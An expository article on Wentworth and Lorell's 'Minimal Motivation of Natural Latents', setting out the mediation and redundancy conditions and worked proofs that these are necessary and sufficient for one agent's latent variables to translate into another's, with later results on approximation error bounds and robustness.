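# Wentworth and Lorell's "Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents"

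## The question of shared concepts and the two conditions

"Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents" is a short theoretical essay about the conditions under which one mind's concepts translate into another's. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, and his collaborator David Lorell published it in October 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the informal research on AI safety appears.

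The essay starts from a spreadsheet in which each row is an independent sample from the same source and each column records one feature. Two agents, Alice and Bob, study the spreadsheet separately, and each builds a model of how the rows are generated. Their models agree on the probability of every possible row, but their explanations may have nothing obvious in common. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an earlier post in the same series, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. Alice's model contains a quantity that she calls the die's bias. The question is whether Bob's network also contains that quantity in some other form.

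Two agents whose predictions match may not share concepts, because models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, a later restatement of the argument, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point.

According to the 2024 post, Alice can guarantee that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model Bob uses, only if her variable satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Conversely, a variable that satisfies both, which Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent, always translates if the translation may add independent random noise. Apart from the model's predictions, the only requirement is that Bob's hidden variables must account for every correlation between the columns.

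### Hidden variables and bits

The columns of the spreadsheet are the observables, X₁ to Xₙ, and X is the whole row. An agent's predictive distribution, P[X], gives the probability the agent assigns to each possible row. A latent, written Λ (capital lambda), is an unobserved variable in an agent's model that helps explain the observables. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the first post of the series, gives a bare formal definition of a latent as any rule P[Λ | X] that gives the probability of each value of Λ for each possible row. Alice and Bob have the same P[X] but add different rules to it.

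Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it twice. The latent is which coin was picked. To an observer who cannot tell the coins apart, a head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%. If the observer knows which coin it is, that chance stays at 90% or 10% whatever the first flip shows. The flips are therefore correlated, but independent given the latent.

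In information theory, the entropy of a variable, H(Y), is the uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a fair eight-sided die has 3, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty left about Y once X is known. If someone learns that the eight-sided die came up even, four equally likely faces remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. When H(Y | X) is zero, X determines Y. Mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the number of bits that one variable gives about another. In the die example, it is 1 bit. The two flips from the drawer have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but none once the observer knows which coin was flipped.

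### Mediation and redundancy

A latent satisfies mediation when the observables are independent of one another given the latent:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]

Λ must then account for whatever two observables have in common. The choice of coin in the drawer mediates between the flips. Mediation alone is easy to satisfy, though. A "latent" that lists the entire row also mediates, because nothing remains uncertain once the row is known. Mediation ensures that a latent contains enough but doesn't limit what else it contains.

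The redundancy condition limits what the latent can contain. In its simplest form, it requires every single observable to determine the latent, so that H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for each i. Equivalently, there are functions f₁ to fₙ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ). The latent therefore can't include information found in only one observable, since it couldn't be computed from the others. This condition is also easy to satisfy alone, since any constant satisfies it, so the interesting variables are those that satisfy both conditions.

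Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the detailed states (the positions and velocities of all the molecules) of two well-separated chunks of the gas. The redundancy condition holds because each chunk contains enough molecules to determine the temperature very precisely. The mediation condition holds because molecular chaos scrambles all other information between the chunks, so once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help in guessing the details of the other.

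Whether the temperature satisfies the two conditions depends on the choice of parts. One molecule's velocity gives very little information about the temperature, so redundancy would fail if the parts were single molecules. Chunks that touch would interact across their shared boundary in ways that the temperature does not capture, which would weaken mediation. The background assumptions matter too. If the pressure is also uncertain, the natural latent is the pair of pressure and temperature, as in the version of the example in *Natural Latents: The Math*. A variable is therefore natural only relative to some division of the world into observables, and the argument about Alice and Bob assumes that they agree on one.

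Even in the gas, the conditions hold very nearly, but not exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure how badly a condition fails using the KL divergence, which gives, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it gives how far the true distribution is from one in which the condition holds exactly.

### Weaker and noisier versions

The series contains several versions of redundancy, and the 2024 post does not use the simple one above. Strong redundancy means that the latent can be recovered from any single observable. Weak redundancy means that it can be recovered from all the observables but one, whichever one is missing. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, another post in the series, illustrates the strong version with a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer gives the same reading wherever it goes in. It illustrates the weak version with a biased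 die, where 999 rolls give practically the same estimate of the bias as 1,000.

Wentworth and Lorell have used the colour of a bicycle in a photograph to illustrate both conditions. In a March 2025 version of the paper, which used the weak condition, they observe that the colour remains obvious when any one pixel is hidden. By September they had switched to the strong condition, and the example became that any small patch of the picture shows the colour. With only two observables the conditions are the same, because "all but one" then means a single observable. Weak redundancy, which the 2024 post relies on, covers more cases but gives looser error bounds.

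The other distinction is whether the observables determine the latent. Suppose that, with probability one half, two readings are drawn independently from the numbers 1 to 3, and otherwise both are drawn independently from 4 to 6. The label "low or high" is an exact natural latent, since each reading reveals it and the readings are independent given the label. It is also deterministic, meaning that the observables determine its value. Now let Alice's latent be that label together with the result of a private coin toss independent of the readings. Mediation still holds. The readings no longer determine the latent, because they leave the toss uncertain, but each reading gives exactly as much information about the latent as both together do. Such a latent is called a stochastic natural latent, and its redundancy condition is P[Λ | X] = P[Λ | Xᵢ] for each i. In the weak version, the right-hand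 side conditions on all the observables except Xᵢ instead of on Xᵢ.

Alice's coin toss shows why the post's main claim allows for noise. Bob has no access to the toss, so no function of his latent can reproduce hers. He can reproduce the label, though, and toss his own coin to supply noise with the same odds. Alice's latent is then a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning a function of it plus independent noise. The weaker form of translatability requires only this. Wentworth and Lorell later wrote, when they presented the 2025 paper on the forum, again under the title *Natural Latents*, that stochastic latents give much less satisfying guarantees and had been the main shortcoming of an earlier draft.

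### Three flips and a thousand flips

Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose, for example, that a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that the observables are three flips. The bias is the obvious candidate for a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. But it fails redundancy badly, because a single head only moves the best estimate of the bias from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves almost the whole range open.

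No other candidate does better. A variable that can be determined from one flip has at most two values, so it is either equivalent to the flip or constant. A constant leaves the flips just as correlated. The first flip fails both conditions. The second flip agrees with it only two times in three, so the first cannot be determined from the second. Nor does knowing the first flip make the other two independent: after a head on the first flip, the chance that the third lands heads is 2/3, and a head on the second raises it to 3/4. Weak redundancy does not help either. Since all eight sequences of heads and tails are possible, a variable that could be computed from each pair of flips separately would have to be constant. *Natural Latents: The Math* reaches the same conclusion for two flips, on the ground that they contain too little data to identify the bias.

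With 1,000 flips, the bias, to reasonable precision, is an approximate natural latent over two observables, the first 500 flips and the last 500. The halves are still independent given the bias, but now each half yields an estimate of the bias that is typically off by about two percentage points or less, so the two estimates are nearly always close. The latent is only approximate because 500 heads followed by 500 tails is possible. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes grouping many small observables into two or three large ones as the usual way to turn weak redundancy into strong redundancy.

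The exact number of heads among the 1,000 flips cannot replace the unobservable bias. *Natural Latents: The Math* explains why, using dice. Anyone who knows the exact total and 999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so the flips are dependent given the total, and mediation fails. Weak redundancy fails too, because 999 flips leave the total uncertain by one. The last digits of the total contain a lot of information about individual flips. The bias has no such digits, and the slight uncertainty that the data leave about it is essential.

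### From natural abstractions to natural latents

These definitions came out of a research programme that Wentworth had been pursuing for several years. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

The programme's central claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant far away from it. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The second is that humans use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and the third is that a wide variety of other minds learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth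 regarded the third claim as more mathematical, so that theorems might establish it, and the other two as empirical.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth put convergence first, claiming that many kinds of agents arrive at roughly the same abstractions. He said these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. By then he had a result, which he called the telephone theorem, that in the limit of great distances the only information that survives is information that every step along the way conserves almost perfectly. He also said that the mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents, or with which of them would converge.

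In December 2023, "The Math" introduced natural latents and a way of handling approximation that the earlier work lacked. Its two main theorems remain the basic case for the conditions. The first, minimality, is that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of the latent's information about them. In the gas, the complete history of the molecules between the two chunks is also a mediator, and a much larger one, so the temperature must be recoverable from that history. The second, maximality, is that a natural latent is the largest variable that each observable reveals on its own. For example, each chunk alone reveals whether the gas is above 50 °C, so the temperature must determine this, along with anything else that each chunk alone reveals.

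*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, from March 2024, gives reasons why a mind might want such variables. In one example, Alice draws random purple and green lines and copies only the green ones for Bob, who adds his own purple lines. Carol watches Alice and wants to predict Bob's picture. If her memory is limited, she should remember only the green lines, because they are the smallest summary that contains everything relevant. The argument for maximality is based on language. Children learn a word like "dog" from a handful of examples, and they agree with adults about its meaning even though they have met different dogs. Words should therefore refer to things that people can work out from whichever examples they see, and natural latents, where they exist, are the most informative things of that kind.

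Both arguments rest on plausibility, and Wentworth and Lorell admit a gap in the one about memory. The general properties of dogs include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers as a compact summary, yet people still organise their thinking around dogs.

The May 2024 post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduced Alice and Bob as agents with different models and worked out what follows for the die and the neural network. If some set of activations in Bob's network mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else. If the activations can also be recovered from either hundred, they are equivalent to the bias.

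This shows that natural latents are sufficient for translation, but leaves open whether a weaker condition would also work. If one did, mediation and redundancy would be just one convenient choice among several. The October 2024 post claims that natural latents are also necessary, meaning that Alice has no other way to get her guarantee. "The Math" had already noted in a single line that minimality implies the natural latent conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as one of their earliest motivations. They made it the main point of the 2024 post. The proof is short because Bob's possible models include some that simply use observables as the latent.

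## The argument step by step

A two-column spreadsheet is enough to follow the whole proof. Let S, A and B be independent tosses of a fair coin, each recorded as 0 or 1. The first column holds X₁ = (S, A) and the second holds X₂ = (S, B). Both columns contain S, so they have 1 bit of mutual information. Each also contains 1 bit that the other lacks.

### The assumptions

The proof in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* rests on three assumptions about Alice's latent, Λᴬ, and Bob's latent, Λᴮ:

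- Agreement: Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution, P[X].
- Mediation: the observables are independent given Λᴬ, and they are also independent given Λᴮ.
- Independent latents: the two latents have no connection except through the data, so P[Λᴬ, Λᴮ | X] = P[Λᴬ | X] × P[Λᴮ | X].

If a model contains many hidden variables, Λ stands for all of them together. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents only have to agree about the observables in question and may disagree about other parts of the world. The paper defines mediation relative to each agent's own model, which doesn't have to describe correctly how the data arose.

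Alice has to choose her latent, Λᴬ, without knowing Bob's, Λᴮ, so she wants Λᴬ to be a function of Λᴮ for every Λᴮ that the assumptions allow.

### Why Alice needs a natural latent

Bob can use raw data as his latent. Suppose he uses X₋ᵢ, which is every observable except Xᵢ. Given X₋ᵢ, every observable but Xᵢ has a fixed value, and a fixed value is independent of everything. So X₋ᵢ mediates between the observables under any predictive distribution.

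Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₋ᵢ. The same holds whichever observable Bob leaves out, so her latent must satisfy weak redundancy. It also mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent, which proves necessity.

In the spreadsheet, Bob can leave out either column, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Three candidates show what each condition rules out:

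| Alice's latent | Does it mediate? | Uncertainty left by X₁ | Uncertainty left by X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| (S, A) | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A constant | No | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The pair (S, A) mediates because it is the whole first column. But if Bob's latent is the second column, it contains no information about A, so he can't compute the pair from it. A constant translates into any model, but it leaves the columns correlated through S. S avoids both problems because either column determines it and, given S, only the unrelated tosses A and B remain.

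Only S and relabelled copies of it work. A variable that Alice can compute from either column cannot vary with A, which is absent from the second column, or with B, which is absent from the first. It must therefore be a function of S, and a function of S mediates only if it takes different values at S = 0 and S = 1.

### Why a natural latent is enough

The sufficiency proof has to cover every latent that Bob might use, including ones that look nothing like Alice's. For example, Bob might store two bits, A and S xor A, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Neither of Bob's bits alone gives any information about S. Together they determine the first column, so they mediate. Their xor is S, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

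The general proof is short if the observables take discrete values and Alice's latent contains no random noise. Suppose Bob's latent has the value b. The observables are independent given b, so any values that are possible separately are also possible in combination. Take two rows that are both possible given b, and turn one into the other by changing one column at a time. Every row along the way is possible too. By weak redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from the columns that stay the same at each step, so her latent keeps the same value from the first row to the last. Since this holds for any two rows that are possible given b, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

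If some value of Bob's latent left S undecided, the first column of the spreadsheet could have S = 0 and the second could have S = 1. By independence, both could happen in the same row. But the two columns always agree about S, so no such row exists.

The proof works because some rows of the spreadsheet are impossible. Of the 16 ways to combine a value of X₁ with a value of X₂, the spreadsheet excludes the eight in which the copies of S differ. If every combination were possible, Alice could get from any row to any other by changing one column at a time, so her latent would have to be a constant. A constant mediates between the observables only if they are already independent. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell describe zero probabilities as essential to exact natural latents. Their 2025 paper says that two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if some exact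 constraint links them and they are independent given its value. Here the constraint is that the two copies of S match.

This proof uses only weak redundancy, which is a milder condition than strong redundancy when there are three or more observables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and a third column contains X₃ = X₁ xor X₂. Any two columns determine the other, so the row as a whole satisfies weak redundancy. The row also mediates, as complete rows always do. But a single column leaves 1 bit of the row unknown, so strong redundancy fails.

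No other latent does better on the strong condition. X₁ and X₂ are independent, so only a constant is computable from each of them separately, and a constant doesn't mediate between the three columns. Still, the whole row translates into every latent that Bob could use. If two rows were still possible given Bob's latent, changing one into the other a column at a time would lead through a row that breaks the xor rule, so Bob's latent must determine the row completely. For three or more observables, Alice therefore needs weak redundancy but not strong redundancy.

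### Noise and the independence of the latents

So far Alice's latent has been a function of the data. The natural latents in the 2024 post may also contain noise that Bob cannot reproduce, which is why Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions only "almost sufficient" for a strict function.

They therefore ask only for a stochastic function of Bob's latent, which amounts to a conditional independence:

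P[Λᴬ | Λᴮ, X] = P[Λᴬ | Λᴮ]

Given Bob's latent, the data provide no further information about Alice's. The necessity proof also applies directly here. If Bob's latent is X₋ᵢ, the equation becomes P[Λᴬ | X] = P[Λᴬ | X₋ᵢ], which is the stochastic form of weak redundancy.

For sufficiency, the 2024 post uses the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Latents from *Natural Latents: The Math*. The theorem concerns two latents that are independent given the data. If one mediates between the observables and the other satisfies weak redundancy, then the redundant latent is independent of the data given the mediator. With Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant latent, this is the weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe between two observables. Information available at both ends must have passed through the pipe, so it can be read off there.

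Their proof uses diagrams, but the column-by-column argument also works in the exact case when applied to probabilities instead of values. Each row gives a probability for each possible value of Alice's latent. By redundancy, these probabilities stay the same when one column changes, so they are the same for every row that is possible given b. Under the independent latents assumption, the latents are connected only through the data, so learning b as well as the row doesn't change the probabilities. They are therefore the probabilities given b alone.

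Without that assumption the theorem is false. Suppose the spreadsheet contains only two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is N, a fair coin toss independent of both, and Bob's latent is X₁ xor N. The columns are independent, and remain so given either latent, so both latents mediate. N is also redundant in the stochastic sense, since the data give no information about it whether or not a column is missing. Alice's latent is therefore natural. Given Bob's latent alone, N is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but Bob's latent and X₁ together determine N exactly. The data therefore still contain information about Alice's latent given Bob's, so even the weaker guarantee fails.

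Neither agent can detect the problem from their own model. Alice sees N as a coin toss unrelated to the data, and Bob sees his latent the same way. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell explain that the models fix P[X], P[Λᴬ | X] and P[Λᴮ | X], but not how the two latents relate given the data. They call the condition that specifies this relationship "pesky" and offer Alice two ways to meet it.

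One way to meet the condition is for Alice to redraw her latent. She looks at the row and samples a new value from P[Λᴬ | X], using fresh random bits. In the example, she would toss a new coin, and Bob could match its odds with a coin of his own. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the data as the old one, so it is still natural, but the guarantee applies to the new latent, not to the original. For example, if Alice's latent was the unknown bias of a die, the redrawn latent is a value sampled from her beliefs about the bias after seeing the rolls. The other way is to use a latent that is a function of the data, which meets the condition because it has no noise that could be connected with Bob's.

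### The 2025 theorems

By September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had adopted this second solution. They require the observables to determine Alice's latent, which makes the independent latents condition unnecessary and removes the noise from the translation. In the exact case this requirement loses no generality, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too.

Theorem 1 is called "Mediator Determines Redund", where a "redund" is a variable that each observable determines on its own. If Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is a redund over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The proof takes two copies of Λ′, one computed from X₁ and one from X₂. The observables are independent given Λ, so the copies are too. But the copies also always agree. Let p be the probability, given Λ, that Λ′ has some particular value. The probability that both copies have that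 value is p² because they are independent, and p because they always agree. So p must be 0 or 1, which means Λ determines Λ′.

This proof needs only two observables, however many the spreadsheet contains. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell had already said that strong redundancy across every observable is far more than they need to match two agents' latents, and that two or three observables would be enough.

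Theorem 2, "Guaranteed Translatability", restates the 2024 argument. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, and that each agent's latent mediates between those observables. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half is Theorem 1, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redund. For the "only if" half, Bob may use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of each. The limit to two observables matters because the paper defines redundancy in the strong sense, and the three columns linked by xor show that the "only if" half would then be false for three observables.

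The paper also derives a uniqueness result. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, Theorem 1 applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. They are then the same variable up to relabelling, as when Alice records S as 0 or 1 and Bob records it as heads or tails. Stochastic natural latents match only in the information they contain about the observables, since each may include noise that the other lacks.

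### What "necessary" means here

The proof assumes mediation and derives redundancy. Without the mediation assumption, the conclusion would be false, because a constant is a function of every latent Bob could use but is usually not natural. More generally, any variable that satisfies redundancy translates, whether or not it mediates. Suppose the two columns of the spreadsheet shared a second fair bit, T. The natural latent would then be the pair (S, T), but S alone would still be a function of any latent Bob used. Likewise, every mediator between two chunks of a gas determines whether the gas is above 50 °C, but that fact is far too coarse for conditioning on it to make the chunks independent.

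A concept can therefore be translatable without being natural. Only a natural latent gives Alice a complete account of what the observables have in common, every part of which is sure to translate. Wentworth and Lorell justify the mediation assumption by saying that people who build such models typically want their latents to explain all the interactions between the observables. That is reasonable for Λᴬ, which stands for all the latents in a model together, but much less so for a single concept such as "warm". Someone who only wanted to know whether that one concept translates could check redundancy and ignore mediation.

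The guarantee also has to hold in the worst case, and the necessity proof relies on some strange cases. With 1,000 columns, Bob's latent might consist of 999 of them. It mediates, but only by repeating nearly all the data it was supposed to explain, and Bob couldn't know its value until he had seen almost the entire row. An agent with limited memory would have little reason to use such a latent, yet latents of this kind are what rule out Alice's alternatives. In the original spreadsheet, (S, A) fails because Bob might keep the second column and discard the first. If Alice knew that Bob always kept the first column in full, (S, A) would be safe to use even though it is not a natural latent.

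Allowing Bob such a wide choice strengthens the sufficiency half of the result, since a natural latent translates even into these odd models. But it weakens the necessity half, because a condition that Alice needs against every conceivable Bob may be more than she needs against any Bob she is likely to meet. The 2024 post calls natural latents "the only way to achieve the guarantee we want", where the guarantee covers any latent that explains all the interactions. Both 2025 versions of the paper add the qualification that natural latents are the most general solution "absent further constraints". Neither version contains a corresponding theorem for a Bob whose latent has to be small or easy to compute.

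## How the argument holds up under approximation

The exact proofs apply only to data that fall into separate blocks, like the rows with S = 0 and the rows with S = 1 in the two-column spreadsheet. No value of either column appears in both blocks, and the natural latent is a label for the block. Measured data almost never have this form, because even slight noise connects the blocks.

### What one per cent of noise does

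Suppose a fresh coin toss replaces the second column's copy of S 1% of the time. The two copies still agree in 99.5% of rows. But all 16 combinations of column values are now possible, so only a constant satisfies redundancy, and the exact natural latent no longer exists.

*Gaussian Natural Latents*, the June 2026 introduction to a series of LessWrong posts, connects the two conditions with work in information theory from the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can both extract with certainty if each sees only one observable. Their measure is the entropy of the largest variable that satisfies redundancy exactly. Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must contain about the observables in order to mediate exactly. Mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. In the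 noisy spreadsheet they come apart:

| Chance that a fresh toss replaces S | Gács–Körner information | Mutual information | Wyner information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.942 bits |

Gács–Körner information depends only on which rows are possible, so here any amount of noise reduces it to zero. The other two measures hardly change at 1% noise. If the 2024 argument covered only exact natural latents, it would apply to almost nothing.

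### How the errors add up

S is still a good latent for the noisy spreadsheet. If Alice takes it from the first column, it mediates exactly, the first column determines it, and the second column leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The approximate form of Theorem 1, in the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, turns such errors into a guarantee:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε_med is the KL divergence that measures how far Bob's latent is from mediating exactly, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainties that the two observables leave about Alice's latent. The proof still compares two copies of Alice's latent, one computed from each observable, and adds up the errors. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, it leaves at most 0.045 bits of uncertainty about S. An uncertainty of H bits means that the best guess is wrong at most H/2 of the time, so Bob can recover S in at least 97.7% of rows.

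The necessity half of the argument holds with no loss in the error bound. If Alice wants a guarantee to within ε bits, Bob may still use either observable as his latent, so each observable must leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent. Conversely, redundancy errors of ε bits give Alice a guarantee to within 2ε bits against any exact mediator. The necessary and sufficient error bounds therefore differ by at most a factor of two.

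Wentworth and Lorell calculate the bound for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so if both redundancy errors are limited to 0.058 bits, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two errors is zero, and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

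This is a test of Theorem 1 rather than an example of a natural latent. The median translates well because it's coarse, and it accounts for less than one of the nearly 4 bits of mutual information between the two batches.

The bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, because each observable adds its own redundancy error. When each of a thousand die rolls is a separate observable, Wentworth and Lorell call the bound quite poor, and they expect much better bounds from grouping the rolls into two halves.

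### The trade-off between mediation and redundancy

Grouping cannot remove the error altogether. Suppose Alice sees one long batch of coin flips and Bob sees another of the same length. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. But seeing the second batch after the first doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias and so adds half a bit of information about it. Longer batches don't help, because the second batch still doubles the data.

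The half bit is a conditional mutual information, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), the number of bits that X₁ adds about the latent Λ for someone who already knows X₂. The June series measures redundancy this way, whereas the 2025 paper uses conditional entropy, H(Λ | X₂). Conditional entropy is never smaller, because it also counts details of the latent that neither observable reveals, and it would be infinite for an infinitely precise bias.

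A July 2026 instalment of the series works out the smallest possible errors for two Gaussian (bell-curve) readings with correlation ρ. It starts from an identity for any latent over any two observables: the two redundancy errors add up to the information the latent contains about the observables, minus their mutual information, plus the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, the best latent is the smallest exact mediator, the one Wyner looked for. For Gaussian readings, it contains log₂(1 + ρ) bits more than the readings share. Splitting this excess evenly gives a redundancy error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) per reading, which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

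The error grows as the readings become more alike. Each reading is in effect a hidden value plus its own noise. When ρ is close to 1, the noise is tiny, but averaging two readings still halves its variance. The error falls to zero only when the readings are identical, because either reading can then serve as the latent.

Alice can reduce the redundancy error by accepting some mediation error. Let r be the correlation that remains between the readings once the latent is given, so that the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − r²). The smallest possible redundancy error per reading is then ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]. The proof that no latent does better relies on a result by the information theorists Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar. At ρ = 0.8, where the readings share 0.74 bits, the curve runs as follows:

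| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 0.05 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.40 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 0.74 bits | 0 bits |

The redundancy error falls fastest when Alice first leaves a little of the shared information unexplained. Leaving 7% unexplained cuts the error by about 40%. In the last row the latent is a constant, which is perfectly redundant but explains none of the shared information. The smallest Alice can make the larger of the two errors is 0.16 bits, and this minimum rises to 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

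These floors also limit translation. If Bob's latent is one of the raw readings, Alice's redundancy error is exactly the information about her latent that he lacks. This error matters less when the readings share more information. At ρ = 0.999 they share about 4.5 bits, so an error of 0.2 bits is minor. At ρ = 0.5 they share only 0.21 bits, and exact mediation requires a redundancy error of 0.29 bits per reading, so there is hardly a shared concept to translate.

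For observables with many correlated components, *Gaussian Natural Latents* reports that the best latent keeps the strongly correlated components and drops the weak ones, so the number of components in the concept depends on how much error is allowed. The post acknowledges that the real world is "not even approximately jointly Gaussian". But the identity behind the curve is general, and when mediation is exact, it gives a positive floor for any observables whose Wyner information exceeds their mutual information.

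### Replacing noisy latents with deterministic ones

The mediators on the Gaussian curve are stochastic, since the readings never determine their values exactly. The 2025 theorems don't cover these mediators, because the theorems require Alice's latent to be deterministic. This requirement doesn't matter when the conditions hold exactly, because the block label is always available. Under approximation it might have been a serious restriction, because the lower-order digits of a coin's bias remain uncertain however many flips Alice sees, and if she discards too many of those digits, the rest will no longer mediate.

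In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. That August they announced their own proof, with the error growing at most ninefold. They first resampled the latent using only one observable, which makes one of the redundancy conditions hold exactly. They then looked for the best latent of that kind and merged its overlapping values.

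In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how they worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the redrawing step could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof.

The conjecture itself still looked true. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for distributions where deterministic latents do much worse than stochastic ones, and the worst ratio they found was about 1.82. They also tried to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of three deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of the first observable and a copy of the second. A commenter objected that if two strings share their first k bits and differ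 randomly in the next k, the shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three candidates has an error of k bits.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the data has a total error (mediation plus both redundancy errors) at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Contributors have since lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. It can't go below about 1.95, because some distributions have a ratio that high. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, under weak or strong redundancy, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

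The theorem limits only the total error, not each error separately. Take two binary readings that usually agree, and a latent that copies the first reading 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error is tiny. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so to mediate at least as well, it must have a redundancy error at least 100 times as large. Alice may therefore have to accept slightly worse mediation to get a deterministic latent.

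The theorem removes the main reason to accept a stochastic function in the 2024 argument. If Alice has a good stochastic natural latent, a deterministic one also exists, and by Theorem 1 it is approximately a function of Bob's latent, with no assumption about how the two latents are connected. But the deterministic latent may not be the one she started with, and the proof gives no practical way to find it. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the constant factor in the error bound. With a factor of 96, stochastic errors that total 0.01 bits allow a translation error of up to 0.96 bits, which makes the guarantee useless for a one-bit concept. A factor of 2, close to what the numerical searches suggest, would lower that limit to 0.02 bits.

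### When predictions differ slightly

All these bounds assume that Alice and Bob have exactly the same predictive distribution. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that two distributions with a modest KL divergence between them can have very different natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a channel that receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs another million, X₂. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and independent of the input if it is broken. Alice gives a broken channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, and Bob gives a working channel the same probability. The KL divergence between their predictive distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because any output one agent expects is about 2⁵⁰ times less likely under the other's distribution.

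The input string is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the data and Bob's contains none. As the strings get longer and the probabilities smaller, the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the KL divergence while the errors shrink towards zero. This rules out the kind of useful general bound Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for.

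They found a partial fix in the resampling construction from earlier in the series, which builds a latent by redrawing every observable at once, each from its distribution given all the others. Alice's redrawn strings are almost always copies of the originals, and Bob's are almost always noise, so their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies about the data. If the two redrawn strings match, for example, both agents conclude that the channel works. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell extended this to a general bound, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

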